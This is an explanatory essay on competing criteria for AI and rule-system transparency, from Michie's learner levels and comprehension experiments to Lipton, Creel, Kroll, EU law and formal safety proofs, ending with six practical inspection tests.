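If the office's assistant gives Ana the right answer, it passes a test of accuracy even if its trace leaves out what produced the answer. Calling the assistant transparent is a further claim. People have proposed very different criteria for transparency, and a system can easily meet one and fail another.

### Michie's three levels

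Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed a three-level scale for machine learning systems in 1988. A weak learner gets better at its task as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

The weak criterion concerns only performance, so a neural network that nobody can read may meet it. The strong criterion requires symbols but doesn't require that anyone can follow them. A program could meet it with 50,000 rules, or with rules that use codes in place of names, as in one version of MYCIN's alcoholism rule.

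The ultra-strong criterion is more demanding because it requires the quality of an explanation to be tested on people, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) criticizes Michie's scheme for not including a way to measure that quality and for considering only messages from the machine to the person. The second omission is a gap for inspection, since a reader who finds a false rule needs some way to get it changed.

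### Muggleton's comprehension tests

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, published in 2018, supplied a measure. They define the comprehensibility of a program for a group of people as the average accuracy with which members of the group can use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The idea comes from the reading tests that schools give to children. Here is one of their sample questions, in simplified notation:

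```
p(X, Y)   if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if mother(X, Y)
father(john, mary)
mother(mary, harry)

Question: p(john, harry)?
```

The answer is yes. John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, so p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", although neither word appears.

The first experiment used four programs of this kind, for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with seven questions on each. The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog. Some saw "mother" and "father" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2 instead, and two-letter codes instead of people's names.

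Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Students who worked out what a program meant and named it correctly also answered more questions correctly. This doesn't prove that finding the name helped them. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that students who are good at following rules may be better at both. Telling students to think of a name before they answered made no difference. The hardest program was the one for "ancestor", which is short but refers to itself, and only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly.

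Splitting off a helper rule such as p1 gave little benefit. The effect was close to significant only for great-grandparents, where the helper rule shortens the program most, and only when the names were meaningless and students answered the questions before naming the program. The experiment departed slightly from the definition because students saw the program again alongside the first question.

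These results fit McDermott's worry about names. Readers may score high with familiar names because of what they already know about families. A test with codes better shows what they can learn from the rules themselves.

The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. It disguised the grandparent problem as invented chemistry so students couldn't use what they knew about families. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got the rule right. The whole group then answered seven questions, saw the rules that a learning program called Metagol had found, and answered seven more. Another group of 21 saw Metagol's rules straight away.

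| Group | Average score before seeing the rules | Average score after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rule first | 1.76 out of 7 | 5.24 out of 7 |
| Got the rules straight away | Not tested | 4.33 out of 7 |

The averages leave out the student who found the rule, but including that student's two perfect scores would only raise 1.76 to about 2.0. Practice can't account for the whole improvement either, since people who were given the rules straight away also did much better than 1.76. The results are good evidence that some rules are hard to discover but fairly easy to apply. However, the students were few and already knew Prolog, so we can infer little from them about how a benefits claimant would manage.

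A more basic limit is that people can understand a false program. The ultra-strong criterion compares people's answers with a standard outside the program, but that standard may itself be bad. If St George's had taught new staff its program's weights, including the 15 points for a non-European name, the staff would probably have become better at predicting the old panel's gradings, which would count as successful teaching by Michie's criterion.

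### Correct explanations that do harm

An explanation can also be correct and leave people worse off. In Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, the effect of an explanation is a simple difference:

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

A negative result means the explanation did harm. To look for such cases, the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands. Players took turns claiming territories, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two was to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

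The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Half of them saw explanations based on the program's rules. Afterwards, this half did better than the others on positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028), but no differently on positions winnable in one move. On positions winnable in three moves, their performance fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct.

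Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", in which a rule must be short enough to learn and take less effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The rule for one move saves no effort. The rule for three moves has seven parts when written out in full, and people seemed to absorb only some of them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used written answers from the same experiments to estimate how many parts people can absorb, so the results don't independently test that limit. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

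In earlier studies of this kind, people wrote the templates that turned rules into English. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. Participants learned to find faults in electrical circuits, where the best test comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. Of the 144 people whose results were analysed, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also got explanations from the language models, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, either on circuits or on two related problems.

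Three language models judged the explanations and rated the generated ones above the older templates. Two of these models had written some of the explanations themselves. The judges had also given high scores to some explanations that ignored how the circuit was connected, which the researchers caught and rejected. A later analysis of the 56 people who had started well suggested that the experts' short explanations helped them with circuits and the generated ones did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The generated explanations came from early 2025 models, and newer models may write better ones. Even so, the language models' ratings were a poor substitute for testing people.

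All these results depend on who the readers are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that an explanation that suits a mathematician may not suit an experimental biologist. A claim that a system is comprehensible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the readers are and what they have to do.

### Lipton on readable models

The best-known way of sorting models by transparency doesn't require any trials. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word "interpretable" for several different properties, and separated three kinds of transparency:

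- Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training method, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Researchers still use this list. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it to classify its models and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

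Lipton's most useful claim for readers of knowledge bases is that rules are not automatically transparent, since a long, unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Simulatability can mean following the path to one decision or taking in the whole model, and a person may be able to do only the first. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands displayed single steps in such a path, but nobody could hold all of its roughly 400 rules in mind at once.

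Decomposability can expose a bad assumption. Lipton mentions a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less treatment and the prediction would stop being true. A doctor who can see that asthma lowers the score has a reason to object. However, the sign of an individual number can also mislead. For example, a model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether it also includes factors such as old age.

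Readable models are also easier to manipulate. American credit scores come from a fairly simple kind of model, which the company FICO says it chose partly for interpretability. Borrowers can improve one of its factors, their ratio of debt to available credit, by raising their credit limits while spending as before. This makes them look safer without improving their ability to repay.

Robodebt's calculation would pass both of Lipton's tests of the model itself. Anyone can divide 26,000 by 26, and every number in the calculation has a clear meaning. Neither test covers the false assumption, which was about how people earn money.

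### Creel on programs, code and runs

Lipton focused mainly on models that learn from data. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) considers scientific software more generally and separates three kinds of transparency, none of which guarantees the others: functional transparency (knowledge of the algorithm), structural transparency (knowledge of the code) and run transparency (knowledge of a particular run).

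Each would reveal something different in Ana's case.

| Kind of transparency | What it covers | What an inspector of the benefits program could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program follows | The program treats a missing record as proof that Ana owns nothing |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | The code has an old limit of 800 although the published rule has 1,000 |
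| Run | What happened on one occasion, including the data and hardware | Ana's file had no property entry on the day of the decision |

Asking whether a past decision can be reconstructed is more precise than asking whether a system is "open". An office could publish its rules and code and still be unable to reconstruct a decision from last March because it has since overwritten the records.

Creel is replying to philosophers who think scientists should stop insisting on transparency where they can't achieve it. One of their examples is climate models, which programmers build from many smaller models and hold together with local fixes that have no basis in theory. These fixes can change what the overall algorithm does in ways nobody chose. Creel answers that partial transparency is still worth having because it helps scientists find errors and explain results. Another objection is that computers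 work too fast for people to follow. Creel rightly replies that people can examine a calculation after it finishes.

The analysis deliberately covers only the opacity that skilled people face even with full access to a system. It leaves out secrecy and lack of training, which were the main obstacles for St George's applicants and people with Robodebt debts.

### Kroll's objection

Kroll thinks this attention to mechanisms is misplaced. In his view, disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. He thinks people who want to judge whether a system is fit for its purpose should find out who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered, why they rejected them, and how anyone knows the finished system meets the requirements.

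One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to judge whether an arrested person is likely to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared its ratings with what later happened. Among people who were not arrested again, Black people had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. This kind of audit needs only inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll explains that the disparity follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates by race and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. A reader who studied the formula line by line would find no mistake in it, because the dispute is about the designers' choice of that requirement.

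Kroll also warns that systems can produce explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. Since people tend to trust machines, a plausible explanation may make an error harder to notice.

His criterion also has a gap. A company could document its goals, test its neural network thoroughly and publish good results, yet have no way of showing one customer that it had used the wrong income, because averages don't reveal an error in a single file. Kroll also admits that the people who need design records generally don't have access to them, and that poorly documented development is remarkably common. It seems to me that someone who objects to the rule needs to know its purpose, while someone who objects to how it was applied to them needs to know the mechanism.

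Neither automatically leads to accountability. *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, observes that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. For example, the staff who reviewed the program at St George's saw its weights but made no changes.

### What European law requires

Lipton suggested that a useful explanation should contain claims that someone could prove false, and should give people a natural way to contest them. European law has moved some way towards this.

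In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

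The words "actually applied" rule out a LaundryML-style list that only resembles the real decisions. The court also required intelligibility separately from disclosure, which fits the experiments on comprehension. Its suggestion about different data would work well for the lender's rule about Northside, because an applicant who learned that another address would have led to approval would know what to object to. It would work less well for Ana, because the company chooses which data to vary and may not think of a record that doesn't exist.

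The EU's AI Act covers some explicit systems as well as learned ones. Recital 12 explains that the definition of an AI system includes approaches that infer from encoded knowledge, but excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. A program like MYCIN would probably count as AI under this definition, but Robodebt's division by 26 probably would not. The simplest rules in this history could therefore fall outside the Act, although data protection law might still apply to them.

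Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

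### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers go beyond explaining an AI system and prove that it will stay within safe limits. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the proof.

Because everything else depends on the world model, the paper ranks world models by the assurance they give. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. At level 1 the model is a learned simulator that nobody can read. At level 2 a learning system generates explicit causal models, and people check whether it gives enough weight to well-known scientific models. At level 3 human experts have fully audited the causal models. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws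 of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the safety specification covers every possible world.

Level 3 is close to the old hope that experts could read everything a knowledge base assumes, so it has the same problems. Experts can approve every line and still not notice that something is missing, as happened with the arteries of the foot in SNOMED CT.

A proof holds only if the model's assumptions do. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the chance of disaster is at most δ, and suppose that the chance of the model being wrong in some important way is ε. Then

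chance of disaster ≤ δ + ε

If δ is one in a million and ε is 1%, the bound is just over 1%. Nearly all of the bound comes from ε, the doubt about the model, so a better proof would hardly lower it. The proof that a car always stops when `pedestrian` is true has this weakness if the network can fail to recognise a pedestrian.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody is likely to have sufficiently complete and accurate models of the physical world soon. Supporters of formal verification reply that a model doesn't have to be complete. It can allow for every outcome that its designers can't rule out, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup system if events depart from what the model allows. But if a model allows for almost anything, it can be used to prove very few actions safe.

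The paper set out a research agenda rather than a finished system. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for it. Formal proof has so far worked best for things designed to match a specification, such as computer chips and small operating-system kernels. A hospital or a city is much harder to model. But even an imperfect proof helps an inspector, because its assumptions must be stated and critics can see which ones to challenge.

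### Six tests

The six tests below combine these criteria with the failures described in earlier sections. None of the authors proposes them as a set.

| Test | What an inspector does |
|---|---|
| The assumption is stated | Finds a line that someone could dispute |
| The statement is causally used | Changes it and checks whether the conclusion changes |
| The terms mean what they say | Compares each label with the real cases it covers |
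| The conclusion is traceable | Follows it back to statements, and from those to their sources |
| A reader can use it | Has typical readers predict answers and look for planted errors |
| It is open to challenge | Checks that an affected person can object and get the result changed |

The causal test comes from Smith's second condition. An inspector who changes one statement and sees no effect should look for a second justification, like the one about the hostel in Ana's case, before concluding that the statement plays no part.

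The usability test measures whether people can correct planted errors, as well as whether they understand the system. People who priced flats with a visible formula were good at predicting its output but bad at correcting its mistakes, so being able to predict a system's output isn't enough to show that the system is usable.

Here is how five of the systems do.

| Test | MYCIN | SNOMED CT | St George's program | Concept bottleneck model | Language model with retrieval |
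|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Rules yes, reasons mostly no | Links yes, general claims behind them often no | Weights yes, their justification no | Concepts named, what the network learned no | Retrieved text yes, learned knowledge no |
| Causally used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, but leaked information may matter too | Sometimes |
| Terms mean what they say | Mostly, though "alcoholic" could record a suspicion | Mostly, with some ambiguous concepts | No, names and birthplaces stood in for race | Only if tests with labelled images confirm it | Unclear inside the model |
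| Traceable | Yes, to the rules | Yes, to the links | Yes, to the panel's old gradings | To the concepts, but not into the network | To a cited text, which the model may not have used |
| Usable by a reader | By specialists, less so by students | By experts with software | Yes, by staff who looked | Depends on the number of concepts | Easy to read, hard to check |
| Open to challenge | Physicians could reject the advice | Yes, but corrections can be slow | Not by applicants in practice | A user may be able to correct a concept | Correcting the text may not correct the answer |

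The table's entries are judgements, and other people might reasonably change some of them. Adding up the passes would be a mistake because the tests don't have equal weight. For instance, a statement's readability hardly matters if the statement has no causal role. The St George's program does fairly well in the table even though it was racist and sexist, because the tests measure how easily someone could have discovered its bias, not whether it was fair.

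The table also doesn't support a simple ranking of explicit systems over learned ones. MYCIN and SNOMED CT are clearly better on causal use, because their programs reason from the same statements that people read. The difference is smaller on what the terms mean. An inspector has to check a physician's answer about alcohol against the patient, much as an engineer has to check a network's "pedestrian" label against the image. Researchers can at least measure the network's errors on thousands of labelled images, while the physician's answer may go unchecked.

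The first test is the hardest to apply because an inspector can't notice that an assumption is missing if nobody has thought of it. It helps to ask Kroll's questions about purpose and rejected alternatives, consult people who know the subject, and run the same case under different conventions.

For Ana's property, the benefits office could meet all six criteria without new technology. It would write down the assumption that its register is complete and make the eligibility rule depend on that statement. It would define "owns" so that clerks know whether a share in a parent's house counts. It would put a dated search of the land registry in her file as the source. It would test its explanation on claimants, planting an error in some versions to see whether they notice. If Ana wrote in to say that the register was wrong, an official would have the authority to correct the entry and rerun her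 case.
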